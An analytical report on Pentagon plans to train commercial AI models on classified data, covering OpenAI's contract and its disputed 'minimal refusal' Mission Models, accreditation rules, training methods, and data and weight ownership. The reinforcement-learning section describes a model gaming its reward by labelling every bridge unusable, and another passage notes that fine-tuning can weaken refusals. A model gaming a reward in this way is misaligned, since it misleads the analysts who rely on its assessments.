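The contract language is looser than the list of limits. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and the ban on having it independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* concluded that the deal permits whatever the government considers legal. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits.

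On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their deal against deliberate domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, which include the National Security Agency and hold much of the most sensitive intelligence, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The terms OpenAI published don't mention fine-tuning or who may train on the Pentagon's data. OpenAI did say that its researchers would "help improve systems over time", which could refer to the models, the classifiers or both. The contract paper of 27 February, one of those The Intercept obtained, adds that OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. The government completely redacted the paper's "System Oversight" section. The papers from Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for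 those companies' contracts on classified use, so the comparison means little.

### OpenAI's "Mission Models"

The strongest sign in the contracts that the Pentagon wanted its own versions of commercial models is a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It is listed among the deliverables in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract, and was for unspecified "national security problem sets". The paper defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

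The last three words of the definition caused an argument when The Intercept asked about them. A model refuses when it declines a request, usually for safety reasons. For example, the public version of ChatGPT would not help the site's reporter rank targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the paper was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract did not include it. Yet the freedom-of-information request had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the paper was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said it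 "was not the final version" and promised the right one, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

Outsiders can't settle this without the final text. Bliss's statement could still be true if an earlier contract, no longer active, contained the phrase, but Evans's denial could not. A government office could easily have released the wrong file, although it is odd that its own lawyer then confirmed it. Either way, OpenAI concedes that the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the Pentagon's wish for a model that rarely refuses is not in dispute.

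A company could fine-tune a model to refuse less and still block some requests with separate software, because developers train refusals into the model's weights, whereas OpenAI's classifiers run outside the model. Anthropic had openly fine-tuned Claude Gov to refuse less.

The name of the task is more relevant to the later plan than the argument over refusals is. Testing and evaluation need only inference, but refinement of a model "designed for national security use cases" very probably includes fine-tuning, particularly if one aim was to change how often the model refuses. The heading also appears in the contract of 27 February, although the government redacted all of the text below it. This suggests that the Pentagon and OpenAI already intended to adapt models to military work before anyone reported the plan.

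That does not necessarily mean training on classified data. Engineers could make the model refuse less by training it on invented material, as with Claude Gov. They could do this in OpenAI's ordinary data centers and deliver only the finished model to a classified network. The visible text does not specify what data the refinement would use, where it would happen, or how either would be classified. The redactions don't show whether the data is classified, because the government justified them by both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and a company might want to hide its training methods even if all the data were public.

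The order of events also makes classified training under the February draft less likely. OpenAI agreed to the expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before it had a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Only the contract of 27 February covered both the refinement of Mission Models and the use of OpenAI's services on those networks, and the sentences that might connect the two are blacked out.

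## What was reported in March 2026, and on whose word

James O'Donnell broke the story in MIT Technology Review on 17 March 2026, under the headline *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data, defense official says*. The headline is firmer than the article. O'Donnell wrote in his first sentence that the Pentagon "is discussing plans to set up secure environments" for such training, which means it could still change or drop them. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the article's opening, including that sentence.

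### The sources

Most of the details come from one person, the defence official in the headline, who spoke "on background". This usually means that the reporter may publish what the source says and describe the source in agreed terms, but not name them. Some officials do this with their superiors' permission and some without.

| What O'Donnell reported | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon is discussing secure environments for training | The magazine "has learned" it; the headline credits the official |
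| Training on classified data should make models more accurate and effective in certain tasks | The official |
| The Pentagon would remain the owner of the data | The official |
| Company staff with clearances might see the data in rare cases | The official |
| The Pentagon would first test models trained on unclassified data | The official |
| Training would take place in an accredited data center, where a copy of a model is paired with classified data | Two people familiar with how such operations work |

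The two people in the last row were familiar with "such operations", but not necessarily with this plan, so they may have been describing how anyone would have to do the work under existing rules. Their account is the part of the story most likely to be right, since classified data has to stay in an approved place whatever the Pentagon decides. The official's remark that company staff would see the data only rarely is much less certain, because it is one person's forecast about a facility that, as far as anyone has reported, did not yet exist.

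The Pentagon had not commented on its training plans when the article came out. That same day, however, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke on the record about finding substitutes for Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Many other sites ran the story, but they credited MIT Technology Review and cited no sources of their own, so their articles add no evidence to O'Donnell's. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* sensibly included the words "if true". Still, the discussions probably took place, since an official described them in some detail and the Pentagon was already working with OpenAI on models for national security.

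### What the Pentagon hoped to gain

The phrase "certain tasks" is vague, and Aalok Mehta, whom O'Donnell interviewed, cautioned that the real tasks are secret. Mehta directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and previously led US policy at OpenAI and responsible AI policy at Google, according to CSIS's *Aalok Mehta*. He knows the industry well but was commenting from outside the Pentagon. He also gave the article's main warning, that secrets could reach the wrong people inside the Pentagon.

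O'Donnell mentioned that models might absorb surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The assessments show why training might help. For example, an analyst might judge from an aerial photograph that an air strike has made a bridge unusable, and a ground report three weeks later might show that trucks were crossing it the morning after the strike. A model trained on ten thousand such pairs of judgements and outcomes might learn which kinds of damage look worse from above than they are. Few such pairs are public, so commercial models have had little chance to learn this.

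Sites that retold the story made other suggestions. Engadget thought a trained model could give better answers about situations that resemble secret past events, though retrieval could do much of that by finding reports on the most similar operations. Developments Today's *Opening the Vaults* listed recognising particular military hardware in satellite images, analysing signals intelligence (intercepted communications and radar signals) and planning logistics for classified operations. These examples were the site's own reasoning, and some are better than others. A commercial model has probably seen very few intercepted radar signals, so training on them could improve it a great deal. Logistics depends heavily on current facts, such as how much fuel is in which depot, which a model should look up rather than learn in training.

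### The test on unclassified data

Before allowing any training on classified data, the Pentagon intended to test how accurate and effective models are after training on unclassified data. The official gave commercial satellite imagery as an example, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Such imagery is practical for this because it is plentiful, resembles some of what military analysts look at, and would do little harm if leaked.

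The official did not describe a design in the published accounts, but a basic version might go like this. Engineers collect 20,000 commercial images of airfields, and analysts record the number and type of aircraft in each. The engineers fine-tune a copy of a commercial model on 18,000 of the images and keep back 2,000. They then give those 2,000 to both the original model and the fine-tuned copy. Say the original gets 70 percent right and the copy 85 percent. For a score p on n images, the uncertainty due to chance is roughly

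standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This comes to about 1 percentage point for the original and 0.8 for the copy, so a gap of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance. The engineers would also learn what the training cost, whether a smaller set of images would have been enough, and whether the copy had become worse at other work, such as summarising reports, which can happen when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task.

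A model that scores well on commercial images might not do as well on classified ones, which can come from different sensors and have a different level of detail. Its score would be even weaker evidence of how well it handles written intelligence reports.

If a model does well enough after training on images that anyone can buy, that could also weaken the case for the plan, because the Pentagon would have less reason to put secrets into the model's weights. To find out whether classified training is worth the risk, the Pentagon would have to test three systems on the same classified questions: a model trained on unclassified data, a model trained on classified data, and an untrained model with retrieval. But building the second system requires the classified training that the test is supposed to precede.

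The test also could not show whether a model would reveal secrets from its training data, because commercial images contain none. A company could photograph the radar at Cape Orlan from orbit and sell the picture to anyone, so a model trained on that picture would harm nobody by describing the radar in perfect detail. The secrets are details such as the maintenance hours and the technician's name, which the picture does not contain.

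Engineers could better measure memorisation by planting invented secrets in the training data. For example, they could caption one image with a made-up name for the technician, train the model, and then ask it for the name in many different ways. The result would hold for those particular conditions. But the official spoke of accuracy and effectiveness, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the Pentagon also planned to measure memorisation.

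Even planted secrets would give only a rough idea of how likely a model is to leak real ones. A real source might appear in one report or in four hundred, sometimes under a cover name, and models are more likely to memorise what appears often in their training data. Whether an answer counts as a leak also depends on who asked. The model could properly give the technician's name to the dozen people admitted to the compartment, but giving it to anyone else would be a serious breach. A test on commercial images can't detect this kind of leak, because the images have no compartments and every tester may see every answer. The Pentagon could therefore get an excellent score on its test and still learn very little about the risk that worried Mehta.

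### What was new

O'Donnell claimed only that the article was the first known indication that makers of large language models, such as OpenAI and xAI, could train their models directly on classified data. The military had been training AI vision models through Project Maven since 2017.

The Decoder overstated the claim in two ways. It wrote in its summary that the plan would be the first time sensitive intelligence is embedded directly in AI models. That is very probably wrong, given the evidence that the government had already trained vision models on classified images. The Decoder also wrote that previous contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. O'Donnell did not write that, and it is wrong because the 2025 prototype contracts were for commercial language models.

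"First indication" also refers to what the public knew, so O'Donnell's sentence would still be correct if Anthropic or OpenAI had already trained a model on classified data without saying so.

### Errors in later retellings

Some retellings were careful. German, writing in Fortune in April, said that the Pentagon "was discussing" such training and that the news had drawn immediate criticism. Others reported the discussions as a decision. AInauten's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* said that "it is procurement policy", although nobody had reported a purchase. The same site wrote that the official had confirmed discussions "with AI companies", but O'Donnell's opening sentence says that the Pentagon was discussing plans, without saying that companies took part. ScatterAI (2026) cited "classified training access" as evidence that Washington was building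 an industrial policy like its Cold War relationship with aerospace companies. The theory may have other support, but no company was known to have that access.

Coverage also tended to drop the words "in rare cases." In *Opening the Vaults*, Developments Today wrote that the companies' staff "would be granted access" to information normally restricted to people with clearances, which makes access sound routine and might suggest that uncleared staff would have it. The Decoder left the words out of its summary but kept them in the article. Engadget applied them to clearances instead, writing that a company employee could in rare cases get one. In the official's account, the rare event is a cleared person seeing the data, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had cleared staff.

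Several sites also supplied the names of the companies. O'Donnell reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon *operate* their models in classified settings. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), written by an AI persona, states in its summary that the two companies "have secured agreements to participate" in the training, but later says only that the Pentagon would "likely" train models from those companies. Engadget made the same guess, which is reasonable, but permission to run a model on a secret network does not include permission to change its weights.

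Anthropic was the least plausible name on any list. Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models* presented the company as a participant in a "classified training program". The mistake probably comes from O'Donnell's second sentence, which gives Claude as an example of a model that already answers questions in classified settings, including about targets in Iran. By then the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Stanley was saying that the move to other models would take more than a month to begin. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved. Michael also maintained that, despite the ruling in Anthropic's favour, the company was still a supply-chain risk under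 a second law, because another court had yet to decide that case.

### What the article leaves open

O'Donnell's article does not identify any company that had agreed to the training, or any site for it. The phrase "accredited to host classified government projects" could describe a government building or a commercial cloud region. The article doesn't specify which classification level the Pentagon had in mind or whether compartmented intelligence would be included. It gives no budget or dates for the test on unclassified data or for the training that might follow.

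It is also unclear who would do the training. O'Donnell opened by writing that the companies would train the models, while Engadget wrote that the Pentagon would. This matters because engineers who run a training job often need to look at the data when something goes wrong, and the official expected company staff to do so only rarely. The training method is unclear too. "Training" could mean adjusting every weight in a model or adding a small set of new weights alongside the existing ones, and the choice affects how easily the Pentagon could later remove what a model had learned.

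The official said who would own the data, but the published account includes no statement about who would own the trained weights, which might contain some of that data in another form. It also doesn't cover which offices could use the weights or whether anyone would destroy them when the company released its next model.

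## How a model would be trained inside an accredited data center

The Pentagon has not published a design for training AI models on classified data, so outsiders can only infer the likely procedure from public security rules and the way companies ordinarily train models. O'Donnell's March article confirms parts of this procedure in outline.

| Step | What the March article reported |
|---|---|
| Approve the building and the computer system | The data center would be accredited for classified projects |
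| Carry in a copy of the weights | A copy of a model would be paired with the data, but not how it would get there |
| Select, clean and label the data | Nothing |
| Train the model | Training would take place in the data center, but not by what method |
| Test the model | Only an earlier test, of models trained on unclassified data |
| Release the model to approved users | Nothing |
| Keep the weights, saved copies and logs inside | Nothing |

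### Approving the building

If the data included compartmented intelligence, the data center would have to be a SCIF. ODNI's rules require accreditation before use, so a new data center couldn't train models on this data until it was accredited, even if its machines were already working.

The detailed construction rules are in ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), but it is unclear whether they are still current. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, told landlords and contractors that ODNI had overhauled its standards that year. By their account, SCIFs now needed radio-frequency shielding built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and TEMPEST measures, which stop equipment from leaking information through stray electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration. Contractors had until the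 end of 2025 to plan how to comply.

On 4 May 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center dropped the requirement for those plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm wrote that version 1.5.1 of the rules, from July 2021, still applies, but a revision is coming, and existing facilities may have to meet it. Anyone building a secure data center in late 2026 would be wise to include the shielding anyway, since adding it later can cost more than rebuilding.

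Stolley and colleagues estimated that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield estimated 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Neither firm was writing about halls of AI chips, which also need a lot of power and cooling. Even on the shortest estimate, a building the Pentagon ordered on the day of O'Donnell's article would not open before March 2027. Using an existing SCIF would be quicker, and ODNI's directive makes that easier by requiring agencies to let each other use any SCIF that meets the standard without a waiver.

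### Approving the computer system

The computers need their own approval. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503, current version October 2024) sets the rules for systems that handle compartmented intelligence. After someone else assesses a system's security, an authorising official formally accepts the risk of running it. The official must be a government employee, so an AI company or cloud provider could not approve its own training system. Each classification level and each environment needs a separate decision.

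Authorising officials can appoint deputies, but deputies can only approve systems whose breach would do low or moderate harm. A system holding thousands of intelligence reports and a model trained on them would hardly qualify, so a senior official would almost certainly have to approve it.

*Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), issued by the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), sets out how to choose the protections. Officials rate each system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They keep the three ratings separate, whereas the rules for ordinary federal systems apply the highest rating to the whole system.

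A training system would presumably rate high for confidentiality, and probably for integrity too, because someone who slipped false examples into the data could teach a model to mistake a missile launcher for a fuel truck. Availability might rate lower, since finishing a training run two days late seldom endangers anyone. The system that later answers officers' questions during an operation would need a high rating for all three.

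The ratings lead to a list of controls, which are safeguards such as access restrictions and audit logs. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest version, Release 5.2.0 (NIST, 2025), came out in August 2025 and covers the security of software updates more fully, which is relevant to a system that would receive new models several times a year.

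CNSS chose its standard sets of controls on the assumption that insiders pose a threat and that skilled attackers may already be in the system. The sets do not address classified information, so agencies add controls from the Classified Systems Overlay, which is listed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been changing its authorisation procedure. In September 2025, Breaking Defense reported that a five-phase "Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct" would replace a framework the Pentagon considered too dependent on static checklists. The change does not seem to have solved the problem yet. Eleven months after the announcement, *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still described authorisation as a major obstacle to getting commercial software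 into military use.

Carroll explains that authorisation covers people and procedures as well as software, so using the same software for a different mission requires separate approval. A secret cloud that already runs a commercial model would probably need new approval to train it, because training involves different staff and data and produces a new version of the model that may itself be secret. If the data included compartmented intelligence, both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to authorise the system.

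Carroll found no government benchmark for how long approval usually takes, but cites one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which it took up to 36 months. Programs can save work by building on a platform that officials have already approved, which can supply more than 80 percent of the controls for software designed to run on it.

### Carrying in the weights

A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. (Companies rarely disclose the size of their best models, which may be much larger.) Staff could carry the drive into the data center or send the file through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

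Before the file leaves the company, an engineer would run it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight produces a different string. Staff at the data center would repeat this and compare the strings. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the model was safe to begin with. The staff would also scan the file for malicious software, because some model file formats can hold programs as well as numbers.

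The engineers also need the company's training software and the many open-source packages it relies on. On an ordinary computer they would download these as needed, but in the accredited data center someone has to check each one and bring it in.

Some commercial models already run on classified networks, including under agreements the Pentagon announced in May 2026. Those copies may not be suitable for training, because companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and training usually starts from a more precise version.

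### Preparing the data

Government staff would have to decide what the model should learn from. To train it to assess bomb damage, for example, they would match analysts' first judgements with later reports and discard pairs in which the later report was about a different target. Software would remove duplicates, which waste computing time and make the model more likely to memorise the repeated text. Analysts would then label the remaining pairs, perhaps marking each first judgement as right, wrong or impossible to check.

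The choice of data also affects who can use the model. Given the rules on derivative classification, the cautious assumption is that a trained model takes the highest marking of anything in its training data, plus every compartment involved, though officials might decide otherwise. Under that assumption, adding one Top Secret report to 10,000 Secret ones would make the model too sensitive for the Secret network.

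Sorting data this way works only if the markings are right. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo behind it attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. Software that checks markings could help prepare training data, although the pilot has no known link to the training plan. The software would also make mistakes, and one mismarked report that it missed could put a Top Secret fact into a model meant for the Secret network.

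### Choosing a training method

Engineers could train the model in several ways. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in classified documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

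| Method | Data | Computing | Human access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Often millions of documents, without labels | Heavy, because there is so much text | Staff check samples for errors and misfiled documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Typically thousands of questions with good answers | Usually the lightest | Analysts write or check the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a reliable way to score the answers | Often heavy, because the model writes many answers to each task | Experts design the scoring and read answers to catch loopholes |

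A common estimate of the computing needed for the first two methods is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose the Pentagon continued pretraining the 200-billion-weight model on ten million reports of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) each. That would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. If each chip sustains 500 trillion operations a second, 64 chips would finish in a little over four days. Supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of the same length, with three passes through the data, would take 16 chips about two and a half hours. Neither job needs a data center like the ones companies use to build their models from scratch. For a single model, getting the approvals and preparing the data would probably take far longer than the training.

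Reinforcement learning would suit the bomb damage example because later reports supply the right answers. Suppose the model is given a photograph of a bridge and generates four assessments, and a ground report shows that only one was correct. Training makes the model more likely to generate that assessment and less likely to generate the other three. But if 90 percent of the bridges in the data were unusable, the model could score 90 percent by calling every bridge unusable. Someone has to read the model's answers to notice this, and those are classified too.

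Continued pretraining would be better for teaching the model the vocabulary and conventions of intelligence reports, but it also trains the model to reproduce their text word by word, including any secrets.

With any of these methods, engineers can either adjust all the weights or train an adapter. One common type of adapter works on the large tables of weights, called matrices, that make up most of a language model. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67,108,864 entries. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. With an adapter, the engineers leave W alone and add the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

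output = W × input + B × A × input

If the adapter has a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Training adjusts their 262,144 entries, about 0.4 percent as many as W contains. A reduces the 8,192 numbers in the input to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192, so the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. This is often enough to teach a model a format or a narrow task, but it may not be enough for a large body of new knowledge.

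An adapter needs the same data as full fine-tuning and the same people to prepare it, but it uses less memory. Engineers can remove it to restore the original model, and they could train a separate adapter for each compartment. Even a small adapter can still memorise a technician's name from its training data.

### Why training is harder to host than inference

To answer questions, the 200-billion-weight model needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which two 200-gigabyte chips could just hold. A common way of training all the weights takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the slope of the error, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That comes to 3.2 terabytes, or 16 chips, before counting working space. Training rank-16 adapters on matrices like the one above would add only about 12.5 gigabytes to the original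 400, plus working space.

The chips also have to combine their results after each batch of examples before any of them can continue, so one faulty chip can stop the whole run. For inference, by contrast, operators can divide the users among small groups of chips, and one group can fail without affecting the rest. A secure room with enough power, cooling and cabling for inference may not have enough for a large training run.

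Engineers also save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model, so that they can resume training after a fault. A full checkpoint of this model would take up about 2.4 terabytes, so 20 would take up 48 terabytes. Any of them might contain secrets, including facts that the finished model no longer repeats. The data center would have to guard them all as carefully as the finished model, and it could not simply send a broken drive back to the manufacturer.

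Finding the cause of a fault is harder too. Suppose the model's error falls steadily for 4,000 steps and then triples. In a commercial laboratory, an engineer would open the latest batch of data and perhaps find 3,000 pages of gibberish from a bad scan. In the classified data center, the company's engineer might not be allowed to read that file. A government employee could look instead, or software could report the file's length and its share of unreadable characters without showing the text. Either check would reveal the bad scan, but not a subtler problem, such as two sets of analysts using the same term in different ways. The official expects that company staff would rarely see the data, but that depends on the government having people who understand both the training and the intelligence.

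### Testing and release

Testers would need approval to see everything in the training data, because any of the model's answers might reveal any part of it. They would compare the trained copy's accuracy with the original's and try to make the copy repeat passages from the training reports. They would also need to check the company's safeguards, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests even when the new data is unrelated to those requests.

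To release the model, staff would copy it to separately authorised inference servers and give approved users access. Everything else produced in training would have to stay on systems approved for the same classified information. This includes logs, since error messages often contain the text that caused the error. If someone copied a checkpoint to an unclassified laptop, officials might have to treat the incident as a "spillage", the government's term for classified information on a system not approved to hold it.

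### The cost of a one-way copy

Engineers can move a model's weights into the accredited data center but can't easily move them out. Each new commercial model would therefore arrive without the military training, and the engineers would have to repeat it.

An adapter trained for one model can't simply be moved to a new one. An adapter built for matrices with 8,192 columns won't fit matrices with 10,240, and even if the new model is the same size, its weights differ from the ones the adapter was trained to adjust. The cleaned data, labels and tests can be reused, which is a good reason to invest more in them than in any one trained model.

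Suppose each new model takes six weeks to bring in, train and test. If the company releases one every twelve weeks, the military version is up to date for half the time:

share of time up to date = 1 − (weeks to prepare ÷ weeks between releases)

If the company releases a model every four weeks, the military version is always out of date. The Pentagon could train only every second or third model, or use the trained model for a few specialised tasks and the latest commercial one for everything else.

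Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that the leader in AI changes "every month", or perhaps every week, which is a reason not to depend on one model. To keep up, the Pentagon would have to train models from several companies, each with its own software. The slow replacement of Claude gives some idea of the difficulty, although engineering was not the only cause of that delay.

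### Where the computing could come from

Commercial companies' classified clouds are probably the quickest option, because some already have secure buildings, staff and approvals. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services expanded its classified services in June 2026 with a Secret cloud for private companies' classified work, and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits reduce the price of computing, but they don't show how many AI chips are available at each classification level.

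CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest laboratories, announced a month later that it would put its cloud platform inside SCIFs for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its partner, the defence contractor Leidos, would handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. The obstacle was clearance, not a shortage of chips, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). CoreWeave's experience with AI laboratories could make it a good fit for training, but the announcement only described what the companies intended to do.

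Training could also take place in the data centers on military land that Hegseth promised in January. A base provides fences and guards, but the building must still be accredited and the computers authorized. A company might use a data center on a base entirely for unclassified commercial work.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centers more secure than either, able to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. It asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, NIST and others to develop new technical standards for these centers with industry. Six months later, Hegseth's strategy still listed the standards as work to be done, and as of December 2026 no center built to them was publicly known. Nor has anyone publicly linked a particular cloud or base to the training that O'Donnell reported.

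### Protecting the company's weights

The company also has secrets to protect. Someone who copied the 400-gigabyte file could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. A classified data center is harder for outsiders to break into than most commercial ones, but the company would have to trust government staff and contractors it did not choose.

The company could encrypt the weights and keep control of the keys, so that a stolen drive would be useless. The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, but some recent ones can do so in protected memory that even the machine's administrators can't normally read. The data center could also limit how much data leaves the system. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than a year to send out all the weights, but the system could still send hundreds of thousands of ordinary written answers a day. To stop someone from walking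 out with a drive, the data center would need to search people at the door and forbid anyone from handling the storage alone. OpenAI also insists on running its models only in data centers, which helps because an enemy can capture a drone and remove its computer.

Full fine-tuning mixes the company's work and the Pentagon's secrets in the same weights. Training an adapter instead leaves the company's original weights in one file, which the company could keep encrypted, and puts the weights produced by training in another. This would make it easier to write a contract about who controls each file.

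## Who would own the data and the trained model, and who could see them

The official who described the plan to O'Donnell said the Pentagon would still own the data. A training contract would also have to settle who owns the company's original weights, the retrained weights, and whatever the engineers learn from the work.

| | Probable owner | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Classified data | The Pentagon | How to treat material from other agencies, allies and commercial suppliers |
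| The company's original weights | The company | Whether the Pentagon could keep using them after the contract ends |
| Weights changed by training | Unknown | Who may copy, use, share or retrain them |
| What the engineers learned | Hard for anyone to own | How much of it the company may use in its products |

The Pentagon might not own all of the data. It licenses some satellite images from commercial companies, and permission to view an image does not necessarily include permission to train a model on it. Intelligence agencies can mark a report so that nobody may pass it on without their approval, and allies often attach conditions to what they share. Before training a model on 10,000 reports, someone would have to check where each one came from.

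### Rights to the trained weights

The US government usually licenses technology instead of owning it. According to HSToday's *The Real Stakes in the DOW vs. Anthropic AI Battle*, federal buyers have for decades let vendors keep their intellectual property and sell the same products elsewhere. Vendors can keep ownership even when the government pays for the development. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, a command platform that came out of Project Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

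The Pentagon has reason to want more than that, because a model that only its maker may retrain would leave it dependent on that company. The Air Force had a similar problem with its C-17 transport aircraft. It planned to maintain them at government depots, but it lacked the rights to the technical data, and some suppliers refused to provide it. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI, uses this example from a 2006 audit to explain the Pentagon's current policy.

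In August 2025, six weeks after the last of the four prototype awards, the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs. Under the guidance, officials who plan to retrain a model should work out how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation. Trope counted nine references to retraining in the fifteen pages but found no answer to what he considers the main question, who would control it. The model's supplier, a competing contractor or the Pentagon itself might do the work. Retraining can also change what a model is for, so a company that licenses a model for reconnaissance might later find that someone has retrained it to choose targets.

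Ordinary defence contracts give the Pentagon one of several licences to software. A legal alert, *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, names three of them. Which one applies usually depends on who paid for the development:

- Unlimited rights, if the government paid for everything. It may use the software for any purpose and give it to anyone.
- Government purpose rights, if both sides paid. The government may let other contractors use the software for government work, but not commercially. After a period, normally five years, it gets unlimited rights.
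- Restricted rights, if the company paid for everything. The government may run the software but has little freedom to share it.

Commercial products normally come with the company's own licence instead.

Suppose a company spent a billion dollars on its original model, and the Pentagon pays five million to fine-tune it. Contracting officers look at who paid for each part of the software, down to the smallest part they can practically separate. An adapter is a separate file, so if the Pentagon paid for all the work on it, the Pentagon would have a good claim to unlimited rights in it. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate part, so the two sides would have to negotiate. A lawyer could also argue that weights aren't the kind of software these rules were meant to cover.

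The prototype agreements are "other transactions", so they need not contain these clauses, as Trope notes. The contract passages that The Intercept published do not assign ownership of a fine-tuned model.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, proposed ownership terms for its own purchases. The draft clause, in GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, covered "custom development", including modifications of a company's system. The government would own a model fine-tuned on its data, and the contractor would keep only its base model, according to *AI for GSA Contractors*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

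GSA revised the clause in June after companies objected to parts of it. The government would still own its data and any custom developments, according to PubKGroup. But the new version protects material a contractor already had and drops a licence to use the company's system "for any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The clause would apply only to GSA contracts, PilieroMazza notes. It would not govern the Pentagon's agreements, although the Pentagon could copy its terms.

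The Pentagon might own the trained weights and still be unable to use them. If those weights were an adapter, they would work only with the company's original weights, which the company might withdraw when the contract ended.

President Trump addressed part of this problem in June 2026 with a presidential memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of data and models. A trained model could enter such an exchange only if the company's licence covered the other agencies too.

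### What could flow back into commercial products

A company might also want to use government data to improve the models it sells to other customers. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) to federal agencies, restricts this. Agencies' contracts must permanently prohibit companies from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public data that an agency has entered, or on the resulting output, without the agency's explicit consent.

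This rule would not stop the Pentagon's plan. The memo exempts AI that agencies acquire as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems holding information classified for defence reasons. It also exempts the intelligence agencies. Even without the exemptions, the rule would not cover a model that only the military can use, because that model is not commercially available, and the Pentagon could consent in any case.

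Trump's June memorandum called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by early September 2026. He wanted it to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate, but he cited as an example the budget office's memo on how agencies *use* AI, not its memo on how they buy it, so the civilian limit on training might not carry over. A 2025 House bill, the *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act*, proposed that the government keep exclusive rights to access and use its data when it buys large general-purpose models, but it also leaves open who owns weights trained on that data.

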